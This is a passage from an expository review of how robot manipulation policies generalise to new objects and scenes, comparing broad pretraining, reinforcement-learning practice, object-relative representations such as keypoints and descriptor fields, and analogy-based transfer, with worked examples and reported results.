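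These are also the developers' own tests, with their own robots. Other laboratories have since got worse results with π0.5. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) ran it without further training on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite and on four household tasks in RoboCasa, another simulator, and it succeeded at none of them. The simulated images and robots differ from those π0.5 trained on, and any of these differences could have caused the failures, so this does not refute the results from real homes. It does show that broad pretraining had not yet produced a policy that someone could install on a new robot and instruct without further training.

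### One demonstration from a new camera

Supporters can answer that a pretrained policy often has the skill already and needs only a small correction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue this for changes of camera viewpoint. On the LIBERO suites, π0.5 coped well with new lighting, new background textures and image noise, with success rates between 93.5 and 96.2 per cent. New viewpoints reduced its success to 48.5 per cent. (The policy must already have trained on ordinary LIBERO scenes, given the zeros that Kowshik and colleagues found without such training.)

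Li and colleagues suspected that the policy still knew what to do but received distorted input. A vision network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a new viewpoint may shift all of these in a regular way. Their simplest correction rescales each feature and adds a constant:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\,F + \beta$$

Suppose a feature normally ranges from 0 to 10 but ranges only from 1 to 6 with the new camera. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -2$ doubles the value and subtracts two, which restores the old range. The features of π0.5 have 2,048 dimensions, so the correction consists of 4,096 numbers, and the rest of the policy stays fixed. Li and colleagues learned these numbers from one demonstration per task, filmed from the new viewpoint, and the success rate rose from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent. A larger correction inside the vision network, with 4.7 million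 adjustable numbers, reached 90.8 per cent. Adjusting 467 million numbers across the policy gave about the same result (90.3 per cent).

A correction this small can hardly contain new movements for forty tasks, so most of the skill must already have been there. The failure therefore looks more like a problem with vision than ignorance of the task. The result does not quite establish that the fault lay in the vision network alone, because the wider adjustment worked equally well.

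General variety was less effective than this targeted demonstration, at least among the models that Li and colleagues compared. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 50.3 per cent success from new viewpoints, and a version trained on the many views in LIBERO-Plus averaged 65.2 per cent. With that training, success rose from 15.7 to 72.4 per cent in the Object suite but fell from 90 to 67.1 per cent in the Spatial suite.

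These tests make only nuisance changes, which alter the image but keep the objects, places and requests of the ordinary benchmark. If π0.5 had been choosing objects by their usual position on the table, clearer vision would have let it do so again. One demonstration can therefore restore a skill under a new camera along with any shortcut the skill contained.

### What trial and error can tell apart

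Supporters also point to reinforcement learning, because a robot that learns from reward finds out what happens when it acts on a wrong rule, while one trained by imitation learns only what the demonstrator did.

Some false correlations exist only because of how the demonstrator behaved, such as the one between braking and the brake light on the dashboard. Trial and error can break these correlations without any change to the training environment. A network that brakes only when the light is on will fail to brake for a pedestrian and receive a penalty, and this mistake exposes it to a situation that was missing from the recordings.

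The robot with the mug is in a different position. There the correlation between the mug and the left side of the table comes from whoever lays the table. The robot can try thousands of movements, and each new attempt will still start with the mug on the left. What reinforcement learning maximises, in the simplest case, is the average success rate over the starting scenes:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x)\,P(\text{success} \mid x, \pi)$$

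where $\rho(x)$ is how often scene $x$ occurs in training and the last term is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds from there. If the mug always starts on the left, a perfectly executed "hang up whatever is on the left" has a $J$ of 1, and so has "hang up the mug". The reward gives no reason to prefer either. If the mug and the bowl change places in one training scene out of ten, the rule about the left side earns only 0.9, and the reward begins to favour the mug.

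That advantage helps only if the robot finds the better behaviour. Suppose the robot still goes left 98 per cent of the time in the exchanged scenes, which make up a tenth of its attempts. It then tries the mug only once in 500 attempts, and it may drop the mug when it does. From its failures it learns that carrying the bowl to the hook brings no reward, but not what would. So the training scenes have to include cases in which the intended goal and the shortcut require different actions, and the robot has to find the right action by chance in some of them.

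### Practising from one demonstration

Kowshik and colleagues applied this to π0.5. For each task they first trained the policy to imitate a single demonstration. The arm then usually approached the right object and attempted the right steps, but it often missed a grasp or misaligned an object. On the ten LIBERO tasks it succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time.

Next, they froze this policy and trained a small second network to correct its actions, using a method they call MIDAS. Every chunk of actions costs the robot one point until the task is complete. Another set of networks, the critic, learns to estimate the future total $Q(s,a)$ for taking action chunk $a$ in situation $s$. Its training target is

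$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action chunk, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A chunk that leads to success two chunks later is therefore worth about −2, and one that leads nowhere is worth far less. At each update, the correcting network proposes 16 variations on the frozen policy's action. The method keeps the eight that the critic rates highest, adjusts each in the direction that raises its rating, and trains the correcting network towards the best result. Because successes are rare at first, it also stores them separately and replays them more often.

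Average success rose from 33.5 to 91.2 per cent. Selecting the best of what the policy already did does not explain the gain. Training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts raised success to only 39 per cent, and searching for better starting noise for the frozen policy left it at 33.5. At one difficult moment that Kowshik and colleagues examined, MIDAS chose an action far outside the range the frozen policy produced, and succeeded where the others failed. A similar method from another group, DICE-RL, reached 89.3 per cent on the same tasks.

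MIDAS also worked on a real two-armed robot. After five to six hours of practice per task, success at sorting two blocks into containers rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate from 27 to 80 per cent, over 15 trials each.

The method does need some initial successes to learn from. Without the one demonstration, π0.5 never completed a LIBERO task, so practice left its success rate at zero. The same happened even with a demonstration in RoboCasa, when the robot had to load a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and close it.

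### Exchanging two objects

Kowshik and colleagues then changed the scenes and tested the policies again without further training. Not every change applies to every task, so the figures for familiar scenes differ from row to row.

| Change to the task | Number of tasks | Imitation of one demonstration: success before and after the change (%) | With reinforcement learning: success before and after the change (%) |
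|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 10 | 33.5 → 34.7 | 91.2 → 90.2 |
| Object's look changed, such as its colour | 5 | 38.9 → 31.3 | 88.7 → 82.0 |
| Object of another shape, same category | 4 | 25.8 → 6.3 | 92.5 → 29.0 |
| Object of another category | 1 | 37.3 → 0 | 98.7 → 2.0 |
| Two objects exchange places | 5 | 38.9 → 0 | 88.7 → 0 |

Practice more than doubled the success rate on the five tasks in the last row, but it made no difference once two objects were swapped. The success rate then fell to zero on all five tasks in all three training runs.

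The good results at the top of the table are easy to over-interpret. Each policy was trained on only one task, and rewording the instruction did not change that task, so a policy that ignored its instruction would perform just as well. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the stability to the pretrained vision-language model. They may be right, but this test cannot distinguish a policy that understands both wordings from one that ignores both.

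The zeros are also easy to over-interpret, because they don't show where the arm went. It may have moved to the old location and picked up the wrong object, or it may have reached for the right object and fumbled in an unfamiliar position. Kowshik and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that the exchanged scenes were too different from those in training for the policy to recover. Results from smaller displacements support this explanation. On three tasks, moving the objects by up to 5 centimetres reduced the trained policies' average success to 63.6 per cent, and moving them by up to 20 centimetres reduced it to 14.2 per cent. A policy that struggles to reach an object 20 centimetres from its usual place may well fail after an exchange, whatever goal it has learned.

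The shape results also suggest a lack of physical skill. Success remained at 90.7 per cent with a different black bowl, because the old grip still worked, but fell below 3 per cent with differently shaped replacements in the two soup tasks.

Those who believe in varied experience can fairly object that these policies had little of it. Each saw one demonstration and then practised in nearly the same layout throughout training. Variety helped where Kowshik and colleagues added it. An imitation policy trained on 50 human demonstrations succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time when objects moved by up to 10 centimetres, against 35.6 per cent for the policies that had practised from one. The number of demonstrations does not explain the difference. An imitation policy trained on 50 successful attempts by the practised robot coped with displacement worse than the practised robot itself, apparently because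 those attempts covered a narrower range of situations than the human ones.

They also made the robot's practice more varied without new demonstrations, moving the objects by up to 5, then 10, then 20 centimetres, and going on to the next distance once the robot succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. For the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, success with displacements of up to 10 centimetres rose from 22.7 to 75.3 per cent, almost exactly what 50 human demonstrations achieved. For putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, it rose only from 14 to 28.7 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent with the human demonstrations.

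This gradual widening improves the robot's reach but doesn't necessarily change how it chooses an object. If each object moves only around its usual place, "take the soup" and "take whatever stands in this area" still earn nearly the same reward. Practice in which the objects swap places would separate the two rules, as would paired demonstrations of the same scene with different requests.

### How much variety would be enough

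Supporters usually reply to such failures that the data are still too narrow, which is reasonable so far. Kowshik and colleagues point out that their tasks mostly involve picking up and placing objects, which π0.5's pretraining probably included, and that harder skills may need more demonstrations. But supporters could give the same reply to any failure. To make their view testable, they have to state in advance how much variety a given kind of transfer requires, as Lin and colleagues did when they predicted 1,191 pairs for the mouse task.

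Training can't directly cover every case in which a robot must choose an object. Six objects can be arranged in six places in 720 ways, and because any of the six can be requested, there are 4,320 combinations even with the same room and objects. The view therefore depends on policies learning from some exchanges how to handle others. The third-object experiment by Xing and colleagues gives some reason for hope, because what π0 learned from the new object carried over to the two original bags, but the test was small. Measuring how success on new exchanges scales with the number of different exchanges in training would test the view much better than another scaling curve for new bottles.

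## The view that actions should be described relative to objects

Describing actions relative to objects would reduce the 4,320 combinations of arrangement and request to six, one for each choice of object. The instruction "move the gripper to the mug's handle" applies wherever the mug is, unlike an instruction to move to a fixed spot above the table. A robot that stores its skill relative to the mug therefore does not have to treat the 720 arrangements as separate cases. Supporters of object-relative representations prefer to build them in, because a network may not discover them from varied data. The robot still has to find the handle on a mug it has never seen, and most of the work in this tradition concerns that step.

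### A mug in a new place

Suppose a robot has learned to grasp a mug by its handle. Viewed from above, the training mug was centred at (0.40, 0.10) on the table, in metres. The mug's x-axis runs from its centre through the handle, and in training it pointed the same way as the table's x-axis. The handle was 5 cm from the centre, so the gripper closed at (0.45, 0.10). A new mug is now centred at (0.50, −0.10) and turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, and its handle is 7 cm from the centre.

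An *object frame* is a set of axes fixed to an object. If a point has coordinates $q$ in the mug's frame, its position on the table is

$$p = c + R(\theta)\,q$$

where $c$ is the mug's centre and $R(\theta)$ rotates by the angle $\theta$ through which the mug has turned. A quarter turn takes (0.07, 0) to (0, 0.07), so the new handle is at (0.50, −0.03).

| What the robot reuses | Where the gripper goes | Distance from the new handle |
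|---|---|---|
| The old position on the table | (0.45, 0.10) | 13.9 cm |
| The old position in the mug's frame | (0.50, −0.05) | 2 cm |
| A point detected on the handle itself | (0.50, −0.03) | 0 cm |

The frame corrects for changes in position and orientation but keeps the old mug's dimensions. It would be exact for an identical mug. In three dimensions, a frame takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. *Trajectory-based Diffusion from One-shot Human Video for Generalizable Manipulation* (2026) still calls this comparatively straightforward and efficient among current object-centred representations.

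Simeonov, Du and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Descriptor Fields* that when mugs differ in shape, a frame works only if it is attached to the part the task uses. Grasping a mug by the rim needs a frame at the rim, and standing it on a shelf needs one at the base.

### Finding the handle on another mug

One early solution was for people to mark the important places. In *kPAM* (2019), a few named points called *keypoints* represent the object, and a network learns to detect them. A follow-up, *kPAM-SC* (2019), gives the example of a mug with two keypoints, at the centre of its top and the centre of its bottom. The robot's action is a rotation and translation $T$ of the whole mug, and the task is a set of conditions on where the keypoints end up. To stand the mug at a point $p^*$ on a shelf, one could require that

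$$T\,p_{\text{bottom}} = p^* \quad\text{and}\quad T\,p_{\text{top}} - T\,p_{\text{bottom}} \text{ points straight up}$$

These conditions work for both tall and short mugs. They leave the mug free to spin about its vertical axis, which is harmless on a shelf, but hanging it on a hook would require another keypoint at the handle. The two points also do not specify the mug's width, so *kPAM-SC* adds a network that fills in the hidden surface so that the planner can avoid collisions. The original system handled large differences in shape on a real robot, in tasks that needed centimetre precision. Its main drawback was that people had to choose and label the keypoints for each category and task.

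*Descriptors* do not need the labels. A descriptor is a list of numbers attached to a point, and training makes the list similar for corresponding places on different objects. An earlier method, Dense Object Nets, computed descriptors for image pixels, while Simeonov and colleagues computed them for any 3D point on or around an object. They trained a network to take a partial 3D scan of a mug, bowl or bottle and predict whether a given point lies inside the object. To do this well, the network has to encode where the point lies relative to features such as the rim and the handle, so its internal activations can serve as the descriptor.

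A single point does not determine the angle of the gripper. Simeonov and colleagues therefore take a rigid cluster of points around the gripper and join their descriptors into one long list, $F(T \mid P)$, where $T$ is now the gripper's position and orientation and $P$ is the scan. For a new mug, the robot searches for the pose whose list best matches the demonstration:

$$\bar T = \arg\min_T \,\lVert F(T \mid P_{\text{new}}) - F(\hat T \mid P_{\text{demo}})\rVert$$

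The search starts from a random pose and adjusts the rotation and translation step by step to reduce the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that a descriptor contained only the distances in centimetres to the handle and to the rim, and that the demonstrated grip had the values (0, 4). If the position taken from the old mug's frame had the values (2, 4) on the new mug, moving the gripper 2 cm outwards would bring the difference to zero. Real descriptors are much longer, and their numbers have no such simple meanings.

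With ten demonstrations, this method picked up unseen upright mugs and hung them on a rack in 88 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 45 per cent for Dense Object Nets. With one demonstration, its success rate was 46 per cent. Descriptor fields remain in use, though some are now trained with labels again; *Beyond Point-Attached Semantics* (2026), for example, uses labelled object parts.

A shared frame for the whole category is another way to cope with differences in size. Wen, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Demonstrate Once*, rescale every object so that it just fits into a cube with sides of length 1. Along each axis, a point $p$ becomes

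$$\tilde p = \frac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the object's two extremes. If the outer edge of the handle is the furthest point along a mug's x-axis, it has the coordinate 1 on every mug, and the robot finds it at 7 cm as easily as at 5 cm. A camera sees only part of the object, so a network trained on simulated models estimates the rescaled coordinates.

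Wen and colleagues tested this on batteries, with one video demonstration per task and nine unseen batteries. Their robot stood the battery upright on a small platform in all 45 trials, while kPAM succeeded in 51 per cent. When the battery had to go into a spring-loaded holder, their robot succeeded in 82 per cent of trials and kPAM in none. The shared frame explains only part of this gap. kPAM moved the battery straight to its final pose, but the battery has to compress the spring first. Adding the demonstrated path to kPAM raised its success rate to 22 per cent. Without tracking how the battery shifted in the gripper, Wen and colleagues' system reached only 38 per cent.

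Rescaling suits objects that are stretched versions of one another. de Farias, Figueredo and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically-Aware One-Shot Skill Transfer of Category-Level Objects*, compare the surfaces themselves, using a mathematical tool called a *functional map*. Every surface has a series of wave patterns, from broad to fine, rather like those of a vibrating drumhead. The demonstration gives a function $f$ on the first object's surface, which is 1 where the fingers touched and falls to 0 a short distance away. The corresponding function on the new object is

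$$g = \Phi_2\, C\, \Phi_1^{\dagger} f$$

Here $\Phi_1^{\dagger}$ breaks $f$ down into weights on the first object's patterns. The matrix $C$ converts these into weights on the new object's patterns, and $\Phi_2$ adds up those patterns using the new weights. The method chooses $C$ so that it maps descriptions of local shape on the first object to similar descriptions on the new one. The robot then looks for a grip where $g$ is high. Another function marks where the object should touch its surroundings.

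The method needs no training on the category. After one demonstration of each skill, the robot succeeded in 15 of 16 trials at wiping, drawing a box, stirring a bottle and pressing a button. The one failure was in wiping, when the gripper hit the edge of a wooden block. These results are evidence that the approach can work, but with four trials per skill and no competing method for comparison, they are weak evidence of how often it does.

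### When the parts are in different places

Two teapots can have similar handles and spouts but differ in where these join the body. Matching one whole teapot to the other may then put the spout in the wrong place. Thompson, Biza and Konidaris (2026) match the parts separately in *One-Shot Cross-Geometry Skill Transfer through Part Decomposition*.

Their system splits a mug into cup and handle, and a mug rack into trunk and peg. For each kind of part, it learns from five to ten examples how the shape varies. It then deforms the demonstrated part to fit the new one and carries over the points where two parts came close in the demonstration. To find out which parts matter, it tries every combination of part pairs on the demonstration and keeps the one that best reproduces the final pose. For hanging a mug, this might be the handle and the peg. With new objects, the system aligns only the chosen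 parts.

Separating the parts also loses information. A cup without its handle looks much the same from every side, so the system can no longer determine which way the cup faces. Thompson and colleagues therefore label the points on each part that lie closest to a neighbouring part, and match labelled points only with other labelled points.

They compared matching parts with deforming the whole object and with a relational version of Neural Descriptor Fields. The original version assumed a fixed rack, but the relational one matches descriptors on both objects, so the mug and the rack can both be new. In simulation, matching parts hung the mug in 78 per cent of trials, deforming the whole object in 64 per cent and the relational descriptors in 42 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the relational version, which normally needs five to ten demonstrations, because every method had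 only one. On a real robot, matching parts succeeded with 23 of 27 pairs of mug and rack, and deforming the whole object with 11.

### Letting a policy learn the movement

The methods described so far work out where the robot should go or what path it should follow, and leave the joint movements to a planner or controller. Other methods give the object information to a learned policy. In GROOT, the system of Zhu and colleagues that handled new mugs after training on one, a person scribbles on the relevant objects in a single image. A tracking model follows those objects through the demonstrations, and depth measurements turn their outlines into *point clouds*, which are sets of points on the visible surface. These points are the policy's only visual input. In a simulated task with a frying pan, the policy succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the original setup and 73 per cent after a large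 camera shift. The success rate of a rival policy with less specific object information fell from 90 to 2 per cent.

GROOT measures the points from the robot's base, so their coordinates still change when a mug moves. The network has to learn from the demonstrations that the gripper should move with the mug.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KeyGen*, add keypoints that nobody has to label. One network estimates which way the object faces, choosing among 24 orientations, and the system turns the scan to a standard pose. Another network places each keypoint at a weighted average of the scanned points:

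$$k_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Training spreads the keypoints out, keeps them near the surface and makes them consistent across partial scans of the same object. A diffusion policy then receives the keypoints, the object's point cloud and the state of the gripper.

For each task, Cao and colleagues trained their policy on 100 demonstrations with one object, then tested it on 12 unseen ones. With random positions and orientations, it poured from unseen mugs in 56 per cent of simulated trials. The best of five other policies managed 24 per cent, and those policies often gripped the rim instead of the handle. Cao and colleagues' policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the training mug, so it still did much worse on new shapes. The full system also learned from more than one object, because its keypoint network had been trained on 30 objects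 from the category.

Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that giving the policy only the relevant objects helped more than marking keypoints on them. Without keypoints, success on unseen objects fell by 11 percentage points for pouring, 13 for putting away knives and 6 for stacking bowls. When the policy received the whole scene instead, success fell by 27, 39 and 30 points.

The main results with unseen objects are these:

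| Source | Demonstrations | Test | Success | Best or main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simeonov and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | Hanging up upright mugs, simulated | 88% | 45% |
| Wen and colleagues, 2022 | 1 video | Inserting batteries, real robot | 82% | 24% |
| de Farias and colleagues, 2025 | 1 per skill | Four skills, real robot | 15 of 16 | None |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Hanging mugs on racks, real robot | 23 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
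| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | 100 on one object | Pouring from mugs, simulated | 56% | 24% |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the tasks and the knowledge built into each system differ. But within each row that has a comparison, better correspondence between old and new objects goes with higher success. This is good evidence that manipulation skills transfer to new instances of a known category, often from very few demonstrations.

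### Choosing the part and the relation

Someone, or some rule, has to decide which part of an object matters, and in pouring that choice can affect whether a plan causes a collision. In *Transferring Kinesthetic Demonstrations across Diverse Objects for Manipulation Planning*, Das, Patankar and colleagues (2025) started with a planner that recorded the gripper's path relative to the base of the receiving container. With a taller container, the same path could cause a collision. They instead described the motion of the pouring container's lip relative to the receiving container's opening. Over 3,200 simulated pairs of containers, this raised the share of collision-free plans from about 56 to 87 per cent. In 40 trials on a real robot there were no collisions, though three or four spilled a little of the pasta or rice.

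Both cases used the same demonstration, and only the frames differed. But Das and colleagues hand-wrote the rule for finding the lip, specifically for pouring, and the system needs the shapes of both containers. Scooping would need a different rule, perhaps with a frame at the tip of the spoon.

Other systems infer the relevant part of an object from its proximity to the gripper or to another object. Wen and colleagues put the origin of their frame at the point on the object nearest to the receptacle, and move it as the task proceeds. Simeonov and colleagues sample their cluster of points from the space the gripper or rack occupies. When they doubled the size of the cluster, success at hanging up mugs fell from 88 to 42 per cent.

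The distance between two parts is only a rough guide to whether their relation matters to the task. When a mug hangs on a rack, the peg is near both the handle and the side of the cup, but only the handle holds the mug up. Thompson and colleagues' method checks which parts reproduce the demonstrated pose, but even it sometimes picks a relation that happened to fit one demonstration and doesn't hold in general. The fixed coaster in Lin and colleagues' pouring task poses the same problem. An object-relative representation can express both "on the coaster" and "ten centimetres to the right of the mug", but it doesn't determine which one the person meant.

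Supporters reasonably answer that a few well-chosen demonstrations can settle such questions. In the mug example, "5 cm from the centre" and "at the handle" describe the same place on the training mug, but a single demonstration on a mug whose handle is 7 cm from the centre rules out the first description. The chosen part is also explicit, so a person can inspect and correct it much more easily than a relation encoded in a network's weights.

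A person usually has to supply the category too. Thompson and colleagues assume that the robot knows it is handling a mug and that mugs consist of a cup and a handle. *3D Affordance Keypoint Detection for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) criticises category-level keypoints for depending on the object and on prior knowledge of its shape. *Local Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023) tries to reduce this dependence by describing local geometry, so that a skill might transfer to other categories. Analogical transfer addresses the same problem.

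### Poor scans, soft objects and missing parts

The accuracy of an object's frame depends on how accurately the robot perceives the object. If the robot misjudges the new mug's orientation by 10 degrees, the predicted position of its handle moves by about 1.2 cm. If it confuses the front of the mug with the back, the prediction is 14 cm off, as bad as replaying the old position on the table. The functional maps of de Farias and colleagues sometimes turned a nearly symmetrical object the wrong way round, including a screwdriver in the drawing task. The researchers did not count this as a failure, but it would be one if the task were to drive a screw.

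Mathematical guarantees about rotation help less than they seem to. The descriptors of Simeonov and colleagues are guaranteed to stay the same when a whole scan rotates, but success still fell from 88 to 58 per cent when mugs could lie in any orientation. Turning a real object exposes some surfaces and hides others, so the cameras record a different scan, which might include the bottom of the mug and miss part of the handle.

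Segmentation, or separating an object from its surroundings, is another weak point. In the real-robot trials of Thompson and colleagues, a person clicked on the objects and their parts to guide the segmentation model. In 16 of the 45 trials with mugs, bowls and teapots, the result was not good enough and the person had to add more clicks. Thompson and colleagues provided this help to test the transfer method apart from segmentation errors, so the success rates are higher than the robot would achieve unaided. Most of the remaining failures with mugs and racks involved thin handles, which show up as only a few points in a scan.

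They reply that segmentation models will improve, which seems likely. Feedback during the movement also helps. Wen and colleagues more than doubled their robot's success at inserting a battery by tracking the battery in its gripper. But if a robot starts with the wrong part, tracking only helps it follow that part more accurately.

Soft objects are harder, because a single rotation and translation cannot describe a folded towel. Thompson and colleagues define their task for rigid objects, and Simeonov and colleagues had tested their method only on rigid objects. Functional maps offer a partial solution, because their wave patterns depend on distances along the surface, which bending hardly changes. De Farias and colleagues had earlier used such maps to transfer grasps between deformable objects, but a grasp is much less than a whole folding movement. The policies of Lin and colleagues folded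 unfamiliar towels without any explicit correspondence, so collecting varied demonstrations may be a better use of effort for such tasks.

Some objects lack the part that an action refers to. In *Learning Category-Level Generalizable Object Manipulation Policy via Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning*, Shen, Wan and Wang (2022) worked with cabinets that differ in the number and shape of their doors and drawers, and warned that explicit estimates of poses and parts may not be enough for such variety. Rescaling cannot determine which drawer of a three-drawer cabinet corresponds to the only drawer of another. A method that always returns the best match will return one even for a mug without a handle, so it needs a threshold for match quality below which the robot stops and asks for help.

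### The right grip on the wrong object

A robot can detect the handles of two mugs perfectly and still pick up the wrong mug. Object-relative methods solve how to act on an object once it has been selected, and they often make the selection easy. Shen and colleagues tell the policy which drawer to open by labelling its points. Zhu and colleagues find new objects by comparing image features with those of the training objects, and assume that only one object of each relevant kind is present. If two mugs are present, their system treats both as candidates.

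The functional-map method of de Farias and colleagues chooses among several objects by computing a map to each and selecting the one whose surface corresponds most closely to that of the demonstrated object. With two bottles in the scene, it selected the one closer in size and shape to the demonstrated bottle. This rule is sensible if the person wants any similar bottle, but if they asked the robot to "stir the other one", it would perform the movement well on the wrong bottle.

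Supporters can reply that selecting an object and acting on it are separate jobs, and that their approach handles them separately. Cao and colleagues, for example, use a detector to select the object from words in the task prompt. A better detector could replace it without changing the grip, and a person could check the outlined object before the arm moves. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding instructions that specify where the intended object is. These plans are reasonable, but success rates from scenes with one mug cannot show whether they work.

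## The view that transfer to new objects is analogy

Methods that match one mug to another depend on both being identified as mugs. They offer little to a robot that has learned to drive in a tent peg with a mallet and now has only a frying pan. A person would hold the pan by its handle and hit the peg with the flat bottom, matching the parts of the pan to those of the mallet by their roles. Some researchers treat this kind of matching as the model for transfer in general, drawing on a theory from psychology.

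### Roles before looks

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) distinguished attributes from relations. An attribute describes one thing, as in WOODEN(handle), and a relation connects two or more things, as in STRIKES(head, peg). A *higher-order* relation, such as one event causing another, connects other statements.

An analogy pairs the objects of a familiar situation with those of a new one and carries statements about the first situation over to the second. Under Gentner's three rules, we discard the objects' attributes, try to keep the relations between objects, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. She called the last rule the *systematicity principle*. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, "the sun is more massive than the planet" carries over to the nucleus and electron because it belongs to the same system as attraction and orbiting.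 "The sun is hotter than the planet" has the same form but no link to that system, so it does not carry over. Overall resemblance does not make an analogy better. In Gentner's arithmetic example, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no more apt than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

The robot's knowledge of the mallet might look like this:

$$\text{CAUSE}\,[\,\text{STRIKES(head, peg)},\ \text{SINKS-INTO(peg, ground)}\,]$$

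with some further relations that make the blow effective. Suppose that a frying pan and a paint roller are lying near the peg.

| Feature of the mallet | Frying pan | Paint roller |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden handle | No | Yes |
| Cylindrical head | No | Yes |
| Pale brown colour | No | Yes |
| Head at the far end from the grip | Yes | Yes |
| Head rigidly joined to the handle | Yes | No, it spins |
| Head harder than the peg | Yes | No, it has a soft sleeve |

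A robot that counted every shared feature would choose the roller by four to three, but if it counted only shared relations it would choose the pan by three to one. The roller is close to what Gentner calls a *mere appearance match*, in which two objects share attributes but not relations.

The mapping also determines how the robot should change its movement. Suppose that at the moment of impact, the mallet's striking face is 25 cm from the grip and 6 cm below the handle, while the centre of the pan's bottom is 30 cm from the grip and 3 cm below the handle. The hand must then stay 5 cm further from the peg and finish the stroke 3 cm lower, because the old stroke would stop the pan 3 cm above the peg.

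The example depends on the table describing hardness as a relation between the head and the peg. If hardness were written as an attribute, HARD(head), Gentner's first rule would discard it. Gentner meant her representations to reflect how people construe a situation, so the theory takes a good description of the task as given. A robot needs some way to get that description.

*A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model that learns relations from simple images without labels. The model represents "left of" in the same way whichever object is on the left, and uses temporary links to record which object has which role. After learning the video game Breakout, where the paddle moves horizontally, it could play Pong, where the paddle moves vertically, on its first attempt. *Human-like generalization in a machine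 through predicate learning* (2018) reports that the model passed a stricter test called cross-mapping, in which it had to pair an object with the one in the same role even though a third object resembled the first more closely. A game screen is much simpler than a camera image of a kitchen.

### Robots with an explicit mapping

Fitzgerald (2015), in *Case-Based Skill Transfer in Robotic Agents*, gave a robot arm mappings of this kind. The robot stores each demonstration as a case with four parts: the movements, the point where each movement ends relative to the objects, a list of the objects, and their locations. How much of a case it can reuse depends on what has changed. If the objects have only moved, the robot needs their new locations. If the objects are new, it also needs a mapping from the old objects to the new ones. If the new scoop is bigger, the robot also needs new relations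 between its hand and the objects, because the hand has to stay higher above the bowl of pasta. Fitzgerald chose the relevant case and supplied the mapping by hand, and the robot only adapted the case.

In experiments on a real robot, Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2021, *Abstraction in data-sparse task transfer*) found that a more abstract description of a task fits more situations, but the robot then needs more information to turn it back into a movement. They also point out that robots which infer correspondences from the similarity of objects rely on hand-written rules, which may suit only one task or domain.

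According to *Situated Mapping for Transfer Learning*, no fixed rule of similarity is enough, because which objects correspond depends on the task. A frying pan corresponds to a mallet when the task is to drive in a peg, but to a bucket when it is to carry water. In the study, a teacher therefore supplies the first few correspondences, and the robot uses them to predict the rest. The robot needed help with the first of 14 steps in a sorting task and the first five of 12 in an assembly task. Perhaps this is because one example is enough to reveal a rule for sorting, whereas each part of an assembly has its own role.

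What a robot learns about a tool also depends on the task. Fitzgerald, Short and colleagues (2019) had a teacher correct a robot's movements with a replacement tool. After one round of corrections, the robot reached at least 85 per cent of maximum performance in 83 per cent of tool and task combinations. The learned adjustment carried over to new combinations in only 27.8 per cent of tests, or up to 41 per cent when the two tools had similar tips.

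### Treating a pencil as a pen

A policy that goes directly from images to actions has no list of objects to map, but *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the idea to one such policy, a diffusion policy. When a robot that has learned to put pens and markers into a mug encounters a pencil, the system replaces the policy's view of the pencil with stored views of a pen, without retraining the policy.

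The system first checks whether an observation is unfamiliar. The policy's own vision network turns the observation into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the system compares this with the embeddings of the training observations. If they are similar enough, the policy acts as usual.

Otherwise, a person supplies a correspondence in a fixed format, such as "match pencils with pens". From each demonstration, the system takes the moment when the arm was closest to its present position. A segmentation model outlines the pen in each of these remembered images and the pencil in the current one. The system then scores each remembered image by how much the matching regions overlap:

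$$f = \sum_j \frac{|\omega_j \cap \hat\omega_j|}{|\omega_j \cup \hat\omega_j|}$$

Here $\omega_j$ is a region of the remembered image and $\hat\omega_j$ is the matching region of the current one. The numerator is the number of pixels that both regions cover, and the denominator is the number that at least one covers. If the pen covers 800 pixels, the pencil covers 600, and they share 400, the score is 400/1,000, or 0.4. A pen lying elsewhere on the table, with no overlap, scores 0.

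The best-scoring memories may still lead to different actions. To check this, the system runs the policy on the remembered observations, sorts the resulting movements into clusters, and computes the entropy of the clusters among the best-scoring memories:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of those memories in cluster $k$. If ten memories split evenly between two behaviours, $H$ is 1 bit. A split of nine to one gives 0.47, and full agreement gives 0. While the entropy stays high, the system shows the expert the current view and the candidate behaviours and asks for a more precise correspondence, for example to align the left edges of the two objects. One correspondence may not last for a whole task. A robot that sorts rubbish can line up its wiper with a piece of paper or a sweet in much the same way, but it has to distinguish them before it sweeps.

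Finally, the system averages the embeddings of the $M$ best memories and gives the policy this average in place of the current embedding:

$$\hat z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} E(o_i)$$

where $E(o_i)$ is the embedding of remembered observation $o_i$. The policy then produces roughly the movement it would make for a pen lying in that spot.

In this example, the analogy comes entirely from the expert's phrase. Once the pencil counts as a pen, the score only measures whether the two lie in the same part of the image.

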